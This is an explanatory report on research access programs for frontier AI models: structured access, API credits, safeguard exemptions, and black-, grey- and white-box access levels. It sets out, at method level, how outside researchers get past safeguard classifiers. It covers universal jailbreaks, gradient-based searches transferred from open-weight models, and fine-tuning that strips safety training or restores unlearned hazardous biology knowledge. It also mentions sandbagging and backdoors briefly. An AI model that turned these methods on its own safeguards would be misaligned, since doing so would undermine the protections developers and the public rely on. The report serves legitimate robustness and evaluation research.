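# Research access programs for frontier AI models: how outsiders get privileged access, and on what terms

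## What research access programs are and why robustness research needs them

A research access program lets some researchers outside an AI company use or examine its models on better terms than ordinary customers get. They may get free usage, looser filters, an early version, a chance to retrain the model, a view of its internals, or a desk in the company's offices. The company, called the developer, trains the model and decides who may use it. The outside researchers are academics, nonprofit staff, independent researchers and professional evaluators whom the developer does not employ.

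Many fields benefit from such programs, but robustness research depends on them more than most. It is the study of whether a model or its safeguards keep working when someone tries to make them fail. The basic experiment is to attack the model or its safeguards, which developers generally forbid their customers to do.

### How a developer serves a closed model

A trained model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and alter the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures for one closed model, Claude Opus 4, including limits on how much data can leave the company's network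 and systems that require two people to authorize an action.

Customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the developer's machines and receive text back. A chat website works the same way but gives the user a page to type in. A system prompt usually precedes the customer's text and contains standing instructions from the developer or from the business that built the application. The end user often cannot see these instructions. The developer has also trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

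A developer may place safeguard classifiers around its model. These are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the method that Anthropic adopted for Claude Opus 4. The company first wrote a "constitution" that divides uses into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and those that might be legitimate but relate to a threat it worries about. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained language models on them to tell the kinds apart. The output classifier scores a reply as the model writes it, so it can stop the reply midway. At launch, these classifiers covered only biological weapons.

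*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less compute. A small classifier that uses the model's internal activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Slower monitoring systems later search the traffic for anything the live filters missed.

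The last layer is administrative, since every request comes from an account that the developer can close. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn a suspected violator, or slow, limit, suspend or terminate the account. According to *Safety checks*, part of OpenAI's documentation for programmers, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. It sends an error and a warning email to an organization whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk, and ends that organization's access if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days.

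### What a customer account does not allow

Suppose a university researcher with a customer account and a budget wants to know whether a filter against dangerous biology questions can be defeated. She is looking for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. She is most interested in universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a domain. Anthropic built its filter to stop these in particular, because the experts it consulted thought that someone trying to make a weapon would need help over many exchanges, so one leaked fact would matter little.

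Her first difficulty is that the experiment breaks the rules. Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking without prior authorization and using another account to get around a ban. OpenAI says it may block users for suspicious biology or chemistry activity. Her best attempts will look the same as the misuse that the monitoring is meant to catch.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that developers had suspended researchers' accounts during good-faith work without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its flaws.) A suspension also stops the researcher's other work with the model. Some researchers respond by choosing milder subjects, which would leave the most dangerous behaviour the least examined. The evidence for this chilling effect comes from informal conversations among Longpre's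 co-authors and their colleagues, and it doesn't show how common the effect is.

The threat of a ban matters more because testing a filter takes far more than a few dozen queries, judging by Anthropic's own tests. Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to get past several versions of the filter, using eight target questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Against an older version, testers sent 695,000 queries and found 13 attacks that worked on more than five of the eight questions, or about one for every 53,000 queries. Against a newer design, they found two in 226,000 queries. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions.

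At the older system's rate, an outside researcher who sent 2,000 queries before losing her account would most likely find nothing, and the filter would look sound. Even the large numbers need some care, because they are a developer's measurements of its own product. In one intermediate version, the paid testers found no fully universal jailbreak, but expert testers outside the bounty scheme found some using automated tools and considerable effort.

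Refusals are also hard to interpret from outside. If a biology question goes unanswered, the input classifier may have blocked it, the model itself may have declined, or the interface may have cut the reply short. Longpre and colleagues list this ambiguity among the main obstacles to testing closed systems. It makes our researcher's work nearly impossible, because she is studying the filter and can't learn anything about it from a refusal by the model. A numerical score from the classifier would help a great deal, because she could see how close a failed attempt had come to the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company gave government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute direct access to such scores.

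The system she is testing can also change during the study, partly in response to her own requests. OpenAI says that under its GPT-5.6 safeguards, a high volume of recent requests that its systems rate as risky can trigger additional checks on every request from the account, even those unrelated to biology. After a week of testing, she may therefore be measuring a different system from the one she started with, and a colleague whose account hasn't triggered the checks may fail to reproduce her results. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks of learning about a jailbreak, which improves safety but makes experiments harder to repeat.

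A researcher who gets an answer past the filter still has to establish that the answer is any good, since some jailbreaks impair the model's reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% of them right in normal use, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. In their main tests they therefore counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. To make that comparison, an outsider would want a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, but developers do not sell those to ordinary customers.

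All of this assumes that she attacks with text alone. Researchers call that black-box access: sending inputs and reading outputs, with no view of what happens between. Other attacks need more:

- A gradient-based attack uses the model's gradients, which give the effect of small changes in the input on the output, to search automatically for an input that defeats the safeguards. It requires the weights, or another model similar enough to stand in for the target.
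- A fine-tuning attack trains a finished model further on chosen examples until its refusals weaken or vanish. It requires the weights or a service through which customers can train the model.
- A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A tester limited to text would have to stumble on the trigger.

White-box access makes all of these lines of work possible. It means full access to the model's activations, gradients and raw output scores, plus freedom to fine-tune it in any way. Grey-box access falls between text-only and white-box access and covers limited extras, such as fine-tuning on one's own data. Researchers have drawn up finer taxonomies, but this rough division is enough for discussing the biology filter. With only text access, the researcher can test only the ideas that she or her software comes up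 with, but gradients would let her search systematically for the filter's weakest point.

Black-box work is still useful. Longpre and colleagues cite many flaws that outsiders found in released models, including weaknesses in less widely spoken languages and susceptibility to persuasion. Some of the researchers they cite used the developers' own fine-tuning services to remove safety training in ways that the developers would not have detected. Researchers with only a customer account can show that a safeguard fails, but it is harder for them to show that one holds or how close it came to failing.

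### From structured access to formal programs

Most of today's programs are based on an idea called structured access, which traces fairly clearly to Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane proposed that developers let people use powerful models through an interface that limits what they can do and stops them from copying or altering the model, rather than publishing the models or locking them away. His main example was GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that approved users reached through an API.

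Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that software is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Developers who worried about misuse had tried withholding some of the information, but he thought this could not work well. Microsoft researchers, for instance, published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that produces its text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it. Developers also cannot recall information once they have published it. An interface avoids these problems because the developer can set rules for each kind of user, watch for violations and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. The developer also needs to control modification and reproduction, since a user who can retrain the model can train away its safeguards.

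This second set of controls hinders robustness research, and Shevlane recognized the problem. He suggested that approved researchers could get deeper access if they promised not to share information that would help someone rebuild the model. Alternatively, a researcher could send the developer an analysis tool to run on the model, and the developer would return the results. In a shorter account, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, he also suggested special logins for researchers and access to snapshots from earlier stages of training.

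The obvious objection is that this arrangement lets the developer decide who may study its products. Shevlane replied that a neutral third party could make those decisions, or that governments could require a minimum level of outside access. That reply works only if somebody builds the outside institutions. He also argued that giving everyone a copy of a model lets each person use it as they like but gives nobody a say in the common rules. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the worry about scrutiny, because a researcher with a copy can report what she finds without anyone's approval.

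The early programs began before any such institutions existed. Anthropic gave selected safety researchers access to Claude from 2022, before the model was on sale. In August that year OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* it eventually engaged more than 50, in fields from cybersecurity to healthcare. They worked with early versions, including one with few safety measures. OpenAI chose them for their experience in the areas it considered risky and acknowledged that this favoured people with advanced degrees or industry backgrounds, typically with ties to English-speaking Western countries. The Financial Times (2023) found that each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and that most of those it interviewed received about $100 an hour.

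One participant was the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became the independent organization METR. It tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and OpenAI reported that the model probably could not yet do so. METR has since insisted that this work, and its similar work on Claude, should not be called an audit. The testers worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and there was no formal expectation that their findings would affect the decision to release GPT-4. They also could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, though OpenAI had itself written that a reliable judgment would require both.

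Outside testing then grew. More than 100 external testers from 29 countries tested successive snapshots of GPT-4o from March to June 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. Academics meanwhile asked for access that depended less on invitations. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommended "privileged structured access" for researchers outside industry, under standard protocols that would apply across models. Longpre and colleagues argued that the existing programs were an inadequate substitute for independent access because they were underfunded, drew on too narrow a community and were open to favouritism. They asked developers to promise not to suspend or sue people doing good-faith safety research.

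Developers have built several separate programs, each with its own way of admitting researchers. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a program that gives safety researchers free credits but does not exempt them from the usage rules. It refers people who study jailbreaks either to a bug bounty, which pays for reported flaws, or to a colleague at Anthropic who can request an exemption for them. OpenAI also has a credit program and, since 2026, a safety fellowship, which OpenAI says does not include access to internal systems.

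### Studying a model and using one

Some programs for researchers support the use of a model as a scientific tool rather than research on the model itself. Anthropic (2026) also gives credits to scientists, chiefly in biology, who want to apply Claude to their own problems. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a similar OpenAI program, which centres on model access, training and support for scientific work. By contrast, applicants to OpenAI's older Researcher Access Program study AI's deployment, risks and effects on society, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

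The term "safeguard exemption" covers both permission to work without a filter and permission to attack one without being banned, and a robustness study may need both. Both companies have programs that relax biology safeguards for vetted life scientists, so that legitimate laboratories don't keep running into refusals. Our researcher might qualify for one, but it would be only partly useful to her. With the filter off, she could get the unguarded answers she needs for comparison, but she couldn't test the filter. For the attack itself, she needs the filter on and an exemption from the account ban.

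*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks any access decision down into which part of the model is involved, who gets access to it, and what they may do with it. The main arrangements differ on all three points.

| Arrangement | Who grants it | To whom | What it adds to a customer account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free API credits | The developer | Applicants from universities, nonprofits and other research groups | Money for queries, on public models and usually under the ordinary rules |
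| Safeguard exemption | The developer, after vetting | Known organizations, collaborators of its staff, bug bounty participants | Relaxed filters, or permission to attack them without losing the account |
| Fine-tuning or internals | The developer, or a cloud company that offers its models | Customers, where fine-tuning is on sale; very few outsiders for internals | Further training on chosen data; a view of activations, gradients or raw scores |
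| Pre-release testing | The developer | Invited experts and a few evaluation organizations | Early versions, sometimes with few safety measures in place |
| Embedded evaluation | The developer | An outside assessor working inside the company | Access to internal systems and staff |
| Government agreement | The developer, by agreement or under a legal duty | State bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute | Classifier scores, repeated rounds of testing and regular contact with the developer's engineers |

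## What each level of access makes possible

Research access programs add different things to a customer account, and a robustness researcher rarely needs all of them. Seeing the model's gradients, for instance, would hardly help her find out why a separate filter blocked her request. Several groups have tried to classify the kinds of access, and they disagree about where some of the most useful ones belong.

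### Three ways of sorting access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what access researchers need, based on interviews with 12 AI researchers and a review of the access used in 66 safety papers published since 2020. It sorts access into five unranked categories: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and "meta" access, such as access to training data and sets of related models. Bucknall and Trager conclude that robustness research depends heavily on fine-tuning and gradients, and makes particular use of logits, the raw scores behind the model's choice of each next word. Only seven of the 66 papers were about robustness, though, so there is little evidence for this conclusion.

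*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) ranks the levels of access. It takes black-, grey- and white-box access from software testing and adds two categories. With "de facto white-box" access, an outsider can run any analysis on the model through the developer's interface but can't copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, training data and internal test results.

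The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't spell out what that is. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to fill the gap. They separated access to the model, information about it and time to study it, then combined these into three access levels:

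- AL1 gives text access, including the model's visible reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a helpful-only version and a switch for the safeguard classifiers. Evaluators also get basic information and at least 20 business days, the EU code's figure for most evaluations.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, control over how the software picks each word, and the classifiers' responses.
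- AL3 adds full access to activations, gradients, logits and classifiers, fine-tuning toward any objective, the filters' thresholds, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and more than 20 business days.

Even AL1 gives much more access than a customer account does. AL3 is largely a proposal because, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluators have yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

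| Kind of access | Bucknall and Trager | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching classifiers off | Not listed | Not listed | Black-box |
| Log-probabilities | Sampling | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on one's own data | Fine-tuning | White-box | Grey-box |
| Gradients | Inspecting | White-box | White-box |
| Information about training | Meta | Outside-the-box | Separate scale |
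| Time | Not listed | Not listed | Separate scale |

The disagreement over fine-tuning matters most in practice. A developer that offered only fine-tuning would be providing a white-box technique under one scheme and a grey-box technique under another. Schemes also differ on logits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which grades how much confidence an audit of a whole company deserves, includes them in its lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues do not include full access to them until AL3. Readers therefore need the list of permissions, because they learn little from an evaluation report that claims only "grey-box access".

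### Text output and the cost of rare failures

A researcher who can see only a model's text outputs can find failures but can't show that none exist.

Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to one particular request with probability p on each try. The chance that n independent tries all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. She has a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer once that quantity falls to 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, this happens at about

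n = 3/p

A failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tries to catch, and one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If 2,000 tries produce no failures, a tester can rule out, with the same confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 670. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when an output's probability is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no instances of it, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

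Such rare failures matter because popular models answer enormous numbers of requests and because an attacker can ask again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open-weight models that had gone through safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 samples per request.

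Software graded these replies, and with so many samples, even a very accurate grader could report failures that never happened. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests even if every reply was harmless. The real error rate was probably much lower, since another model in the test, Olmo-3-7B, had flagged replies for only 17.9% of requests.

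By the same arithmetic, a researcher who succeeded as often as Anthropic's testers did against its older filter would need roughly 160,000 queries for a 95% chance of finding one new, broadly effective jailbreak. Human testers learn from their failures, so their queries aren't independent, and a skilled tester may need fewer.

### Visible reasoning, helpful-only versions and switched-off filters

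Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to Charnock and colleagues, reading it helps evaluators distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability and notice dangerous patterns of reasoning. After a failed jailbreak, our researcher might see from the chain of thought that the model had classed the request as harmful, or that it had tried to answer and got the biology wrong.

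She should treat the chain of thought as only a clue about the cause. Casper and colleagues warn that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the process that produced those decisions, and a chain of thought may have the same problem. It also won't show how the filter works, because the filter is a separate model.

A researcher who has access to a helpful-only model and can turn the classifiers off can test each safeguard separately. She can run the same requests through the ordinary model and the helpful-only model, each with the classifiers on and off. The helpful-only model with the classifiers off shows what the model can do without safeguards. Turning the classifiers on shows what they stop by themselves, and the ordinary model with the classifiers off shows what refusal training stops. With only a customer account, it is hard to tell which safeguard caused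 a refusal.

Charnock and colleagues classify all this as black-box access because the evaluator still sees only text. So for this experiment, which systems she may query matters more than how much of their internals she can see.

She needs the classifier's scores to see how close a blocked attack came to getting through, because the switch doesn't show this. She may also underestimate the model's ability. A helpful-only model can fail a question because she prompted it badly or gave it poor tools, or because it underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. She may not be able to identify the cause from the model's text alone.

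### Log-probabilities: one call in place of 300,000

Language models write in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the interface returns log-probabilities for text that the researcher supplies, she can write a harmful answer herself and ask how likely the model was to produce it. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole answer:

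log P(answer | request) = sum over tokens of log P(token | request and earlier tokens)

Take again a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000. By sampling, she needs about 300,000 replies, and somebody or something has to grade them all. Scoring one chosen answer takes a single call. The result, however, is only a lower bound on the probability that she cares about, since the model could give harmful information in countless other wordings:

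P(any harmful answer) ≥ P(chosen answer)

If an answer is 40 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one half, the probability of that exact text is about one in a trillion, even if the model almost always reveals the information in some form. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model is safe. Scoring works better for very short answers, such as a name or a number. It also helps researchers compare different wordings of a request. If rewording a request makes the same harmful answer a thousand times more likely, the rewording is probably a step towards a jailbreak, even if the model has not yet produced a harmful reply.

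Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, relied mainly on such scores. They acknowledged that the probability of one specific answer may not reflect the true chance that a model gives a useful harmful answer, but measuring it took little enough computation that they could study a great many requests. They measured the probabilities on a small set of requests and extrapolated from the ten highest to predict the worst case in a larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their tests of the single worst request, 72% of forecasts came that close, and 34% dangerously underestimated the risk.

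This would greatly help an outsider with a limited budget, since she could learn something from attacks that all failed. But most of the team worked at Anthropic and studied Claude models, so she could repeat the work only if Anthropic gave her the same scores. Her calculation needs scores for text that she supplies. Bucknall and Trager explain that some interfaces provide these, while others show probabilities only for tokens the model wrote or for the few most likely alternatives.

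### Fine-tuning as a test of hidden capabilities

Sampling and scoring let outsiders examine the model as it stands. Fine-tuning lets them change it to test whether safety training has removed a dangerous capability or only hidden it.

The most direct comparison comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used eight "unlearning" methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to lose its knowledge of biology that could be misused. They kept eight versions from each method and added one published by another group, for a total of 65 models. They ran 11 attacks on each model and measured its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Five attacks changed only the input. The other six tampered with the model, either by disturbing its internal activations or by altering its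 weights through fine-tuning or pruning.

The results for representation rerouting, the unlearning method with the best overall score, show why the type of access matters. The original model got 70% of the questions right, and the unlearned version got 26%. The best input attack raised this only to 28%, so a tester who could change only the input would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

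On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed an input attack, which it kept secret from team members outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models. The fine-tuning never took more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and against six of the eight defenses, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. One defense mostly resisted fine-tuning, but it had damaged the model so badly that its output was often not fluent.

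Two of the five input attacks used the model's gradients and a third used its probabilities, so the comparison was not simply between text-only and deeper access. Fine-tuning did better even than attackers who could see inside the model but could change only its input. Che and colleagues therefore propose fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract, including from models that the public can reach only through text. They also tried to predict how badly each model would fail under the worst input attack, and including tampering attacks among four predictors raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

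The results may not hold for larger models, because every model descended from the same fairly small one. The team also tested nine models against jailbreaks. Fine-tuning again tended to do best, but nine models were too few to show whether tampering predicted the success of input attacks. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, so it may have taught the models something new. With so few examples, though, it seems much more likely that the models recovered suppressed knowledge.

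A successful fine-tuning attack shows that the knowledge it recovers is still in the model, and that the developer's protection depends on nobody finding an input that draws it out. It doesn't prove that a customer could get the same knowledge by prompting the model.

### Activations and gradients

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes an input. Angell and colleagues used them to make rare failures much cheaper to measure. They altered the activations to create an unsafe variant of the model, collected replies from the variant, and corrected for the fact that the original would have given those replies less often. In symbols, they averaged

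h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

over the replies x, where h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability that the original model gives that reply, and Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe variant gives it. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas the 3/p rule asks for 30,000 just to see one failure. Unlike the score of a single chosen answer, this method estimates the total probability of harm, because it draws on many different wordings.

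Angell and colleagues mention prompting and fine-tuning as other ways to make an unsafe variant. In principle, a developer could enable a similar method without exposing activations by offering a helpful-only version and log-probabilities from both models. The method would work well only if the two models' likely replies were similar enough.

Even a precise estimate covers only one request. The same study found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

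Full internal access can also provide evidence that a model lacks a particular flaw. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. A tester with only text access can collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander to conservatives or liberals, but it may still do so in the next one. If a tester with internal access found that the model's internal state contained no usable trace of the user's politics, the model would have nothing on which to base the pandering. This is hard to establish, because the available methods can miss traces. One researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 was fairly confident that no such method was yet mature enough to support firm claims about safety.

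Backdoors are the clearest case for this level of access. Charnock and colleagues argue that backdoors remain very hard to find through text, even when an evaluator has the full training data and the document that sets out the model's intended behaviour.

Access to the main model's internals may not show our researcher how the biology filter works. She would need permission to test the classifier directly, which AL3 includes. Developers have security reasons to hesitate before granting any of this access, since log-probabilities and internal values can help an outsider reconstruct parts of a model.

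### Information and time

Information about a system can change how researchers interpret an experiment. Bucknall and Trager describe a paper whose author tried to explain a model's behaviour by its training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never had that training.

This problem also arises in robustness research. If a model can't answer a dangerous biology question, its developer may have kept the relevant papers out of the training data, or may have trained the model to withhold what it learned from them. Che and colleagues tested suppressed knowledge and found that a few steps of fine-tuning restored it. Knowledge the model never learned should be much harder to elicit. A researcher who knows which subjects the developer excluded, and how much of that material got past the data filters, can judge whether fine-tuning is likely to reveal anything.

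An outside evaluator also needs to know whether the system she tested is the one customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a relaxed filter threshold, a new tool or a different rule for routing requests can change the risk even when the underlying model stays the same.

Developers' disclosures about their safeguards range from a bare list, to performance figures, to the exact thresholds and the attacks used in training. At a minimum, developers may offer little more than an assurance about their internal test results. For example, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own results. Such a statement is useful, but an evaluator can't check it without seeing those results.

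Whatever the level of access, time limits what evaluators can do with it. At one reply every two seconds, day and night, collecting 300,000 replies takes a week, which is about how long outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. If the period is longer, though, the developer may change the model so much before release that the results no longer apply.

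Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short schedule because they reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. Fine-tuning adds to the time needed. Casper and colleagues note that developers often spend weeks or months finding the right settings for it, so an evaluator who doesn't get the developer's code may spend all the available time on preparation.

### Whether deeper access is always better

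Much published jailbreak work needed only text access. Casper and colleagues, who argue for deeper access, concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that some of the most effective attacks were prompts people wrote, with or without help from software. Gradients are also less helpful for text than for images, because an attacker can change a pixel's colour very slightly but can't make a similarly small change to a word.

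*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also as valuable in itself because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. An attack on activations, by contrast, may expose a failure that no customer could trigger. Text prompts avoid this problem, provided that the tester has the same version, filters and settings as the public.

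The published record partly reflects what researchers were able to try. Outsiders mostly had only text to work with, so the number of text-only jailbreaks does not show that text is enough. In Bucknall and Trager's sample, company researchers relied on their own organization's models in 26 of 37 papers, while academics had such access in one of 18. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all of them primarily academics, said that access often decided which projects they pursued.

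An attack labeled "text-only" may still have required full access to a different model. Attackers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a gradient-based search on an open-weight model, then sent the results to the closed models as text. Such searches also find strings that look like gibberish, which a person would be unlikely to think of.

### Which access suits which question

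The best order in which to ask for access depends on the question.

| Question | Ask for first | Then | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone break the live system? | Text, with permission to attack and a large query budget | Gradients, to guide the search | Whether an untried attack would work |
| Which safeguard stopped an attack, and how narrowly? | Classifier scores and switches | A helpful-only version; visible reasoning | Whether the result holds after an update |
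| How often does a given request produce harm? | Log-probabilities, with an unsafe variant to sample from | Very large samples | The rate for reworded requests |
| Has training removed a capability or hidden it? | Fine-tuning on one's own data | Activations; facts about excluded training data | Whether a customer could reach it through text |
| Does the model contain a backdoor? | Activations and gradients | Fine-tuning; training data | Whether the search missed one |

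The researcher testing the biology filter most needs permission to attack it and a large number of queries, because she can't run the experiment without them. Classifier scores come next, since they distinguish between thousands of refusals that otherwise look identical. A helpful-only version is third, because she needs it to judge whether an answer that gets through is any good. Log-probabilities and fine-tuning would help her study the model behind the filter, which matters if she wants to know what happens once the filter fails. The main model's gradients come last, though the classifier's gradients would rank much higher.

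Someone looking for backdoors should nearly reverse that order, but would have less evidence to go on. The case for fine-tuning rests on a direct comparison across 65 models, all of them small and open-weight. There is no public outside trial of full internal access to the largest closed models, so it is hard to judge how much that access would reveal.

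## Free API credits and fellowships

A researcher with no contacts at an AI company can apply for free credits or a fellowship. Credits cover queries to models that anyone can already pay to use. A fellowship pays for her time and pairs her with company staff.

### From application to first query

Researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in API credits through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. Applicants describe their research question and how they plan to use OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*. The subjects OpenAI lists include robustness, with questions about typos, rephrased prompts and adversarial inputs.

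OpenAI reviews applications for API credits in March, June, September and December. It gives two slightly different estimates of when the credits arrive: up to four weeks after the applicant hears the decision, or four to six weeks after the quarterly review ends. A researcher who applies in April will probably make her first free query in July or August.

OpenAI's free credits work on any of its public models and expire after a year. OpenAI does not extend them, nor does it transfer them if a researcher moves to another university. A researcher who needs more has to apply again and report their progress. OpenAI also caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. A new account needs a payment card on file before the researcher can ask for a higher cap, even if the credits cover all their usage.

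Anthropic reviews applications to its External Researcher Access Program on the first Monday of each month. Successful applicants usually get $1,000 in API credits, occasionally more. The credits cover its standard models but can't be used on the Claude website. A research group can apply with one shared account and divide the credits among its members. Anthropic has no fine-tuning API of its own, and the credits do not cover the preview of Claude fine-tuning on Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock.

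Anthropic handles requests for retired models through a separate form. Companies stop selling older models, which makes published results hard to check. Our researcher needs the old model to repeat a jailbreak experiment that was run on it, or to find out whether its successor resists the same attack better. Anthropic grants access only in special cases and for certain models, and it charges its standard prices, so she would probably have to pay for a replication study from another budget.

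A researcher who wins an award may still be unable to start work. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten academic access programs, including these two. Nine stated who could apply, but six, including Anthropic's, did not state how long access lasted. Seven reported nothing about whether recipients used their awards or what resulted. Language models classified the documents in two separate passes, which agreed on all three counts.

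Lavinda also described a delay in using her own award, a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team. Her university required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked for approval to use the workspace with public or unrestricted research information, received an automated ticket, and had no substantive answer eighteen days later. One case can't show how common such delays are, and this award was for seats, not API credits. But someone with OpenAI credits would lose part of the year they have to use them while waiting for a similar approval.

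### Programs at other companies

*Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* describes Google's nearest equivalent, the Gemini Academic Program. Academic researchers can apply for API credits and higher rate limits, and Google reviews applications monthly. Google doesn't state how much credit it offers and can take the credits back at its discretion. Google's interests include safety evaluations, and one group it quotes has tested whether pop-up windows distract Gemini when the model operates a computer. Google still listed the program in June 2026, according to a copy of its documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026).

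Google has a second program for cloud computing, which could help a researcher rent machines to run an open-weight model. The program has offered PhD students up to $1,000, and Google's *Application guidelines* give a decision time of six to eight weeks.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, also lists a Google DeepMind fund for outside safety research, worth $5 million to $15 million a year. The listing relies on a third-party directory of grants, so the fund's size and current status are uncertain.

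Microsoft has offered larger awards. A fall 2023 call under its *Foundation Models Academic Research (AFMR)* program offered up to $20,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud service. Recipients could also get access to OpenAI models, where they could fine-tune the GPT-3 series but only prompt GPT-4. It is unclear whether Microsoft is taking applications in 2026. US researchers can also access Azure's models through the National AI Research Resource pilot, a public program to which Microsoft contributes.

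Amazon's awards can be larger. Its spring 2026 call on AI for information security offered up to $80,000 in cash and $40,000 in cloud credits, according to *Call for Proposals, AI for Information Security (Spring 2026)*. The topics included securing foundation models, and the deadline was May 6. In the previous cycle, Amazon gave awards to 68 people at 49 universities in 11 countries, according to the University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* (2026). The cash is unrestricted, so it is more useful than one company's credits to a researcher comparing several companies' models.

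The Future of Life Institute found no outside mentorship or grant program dedicated to safety at Meta, xAI or Mistral, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Its 2025 review, *Supporting External Safety Research*, also found none at Meta or xAI. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* mentions that Meta has expanded academic partnerships and grants, including for responsible AI, but names no program a robustness researcher could apply to.

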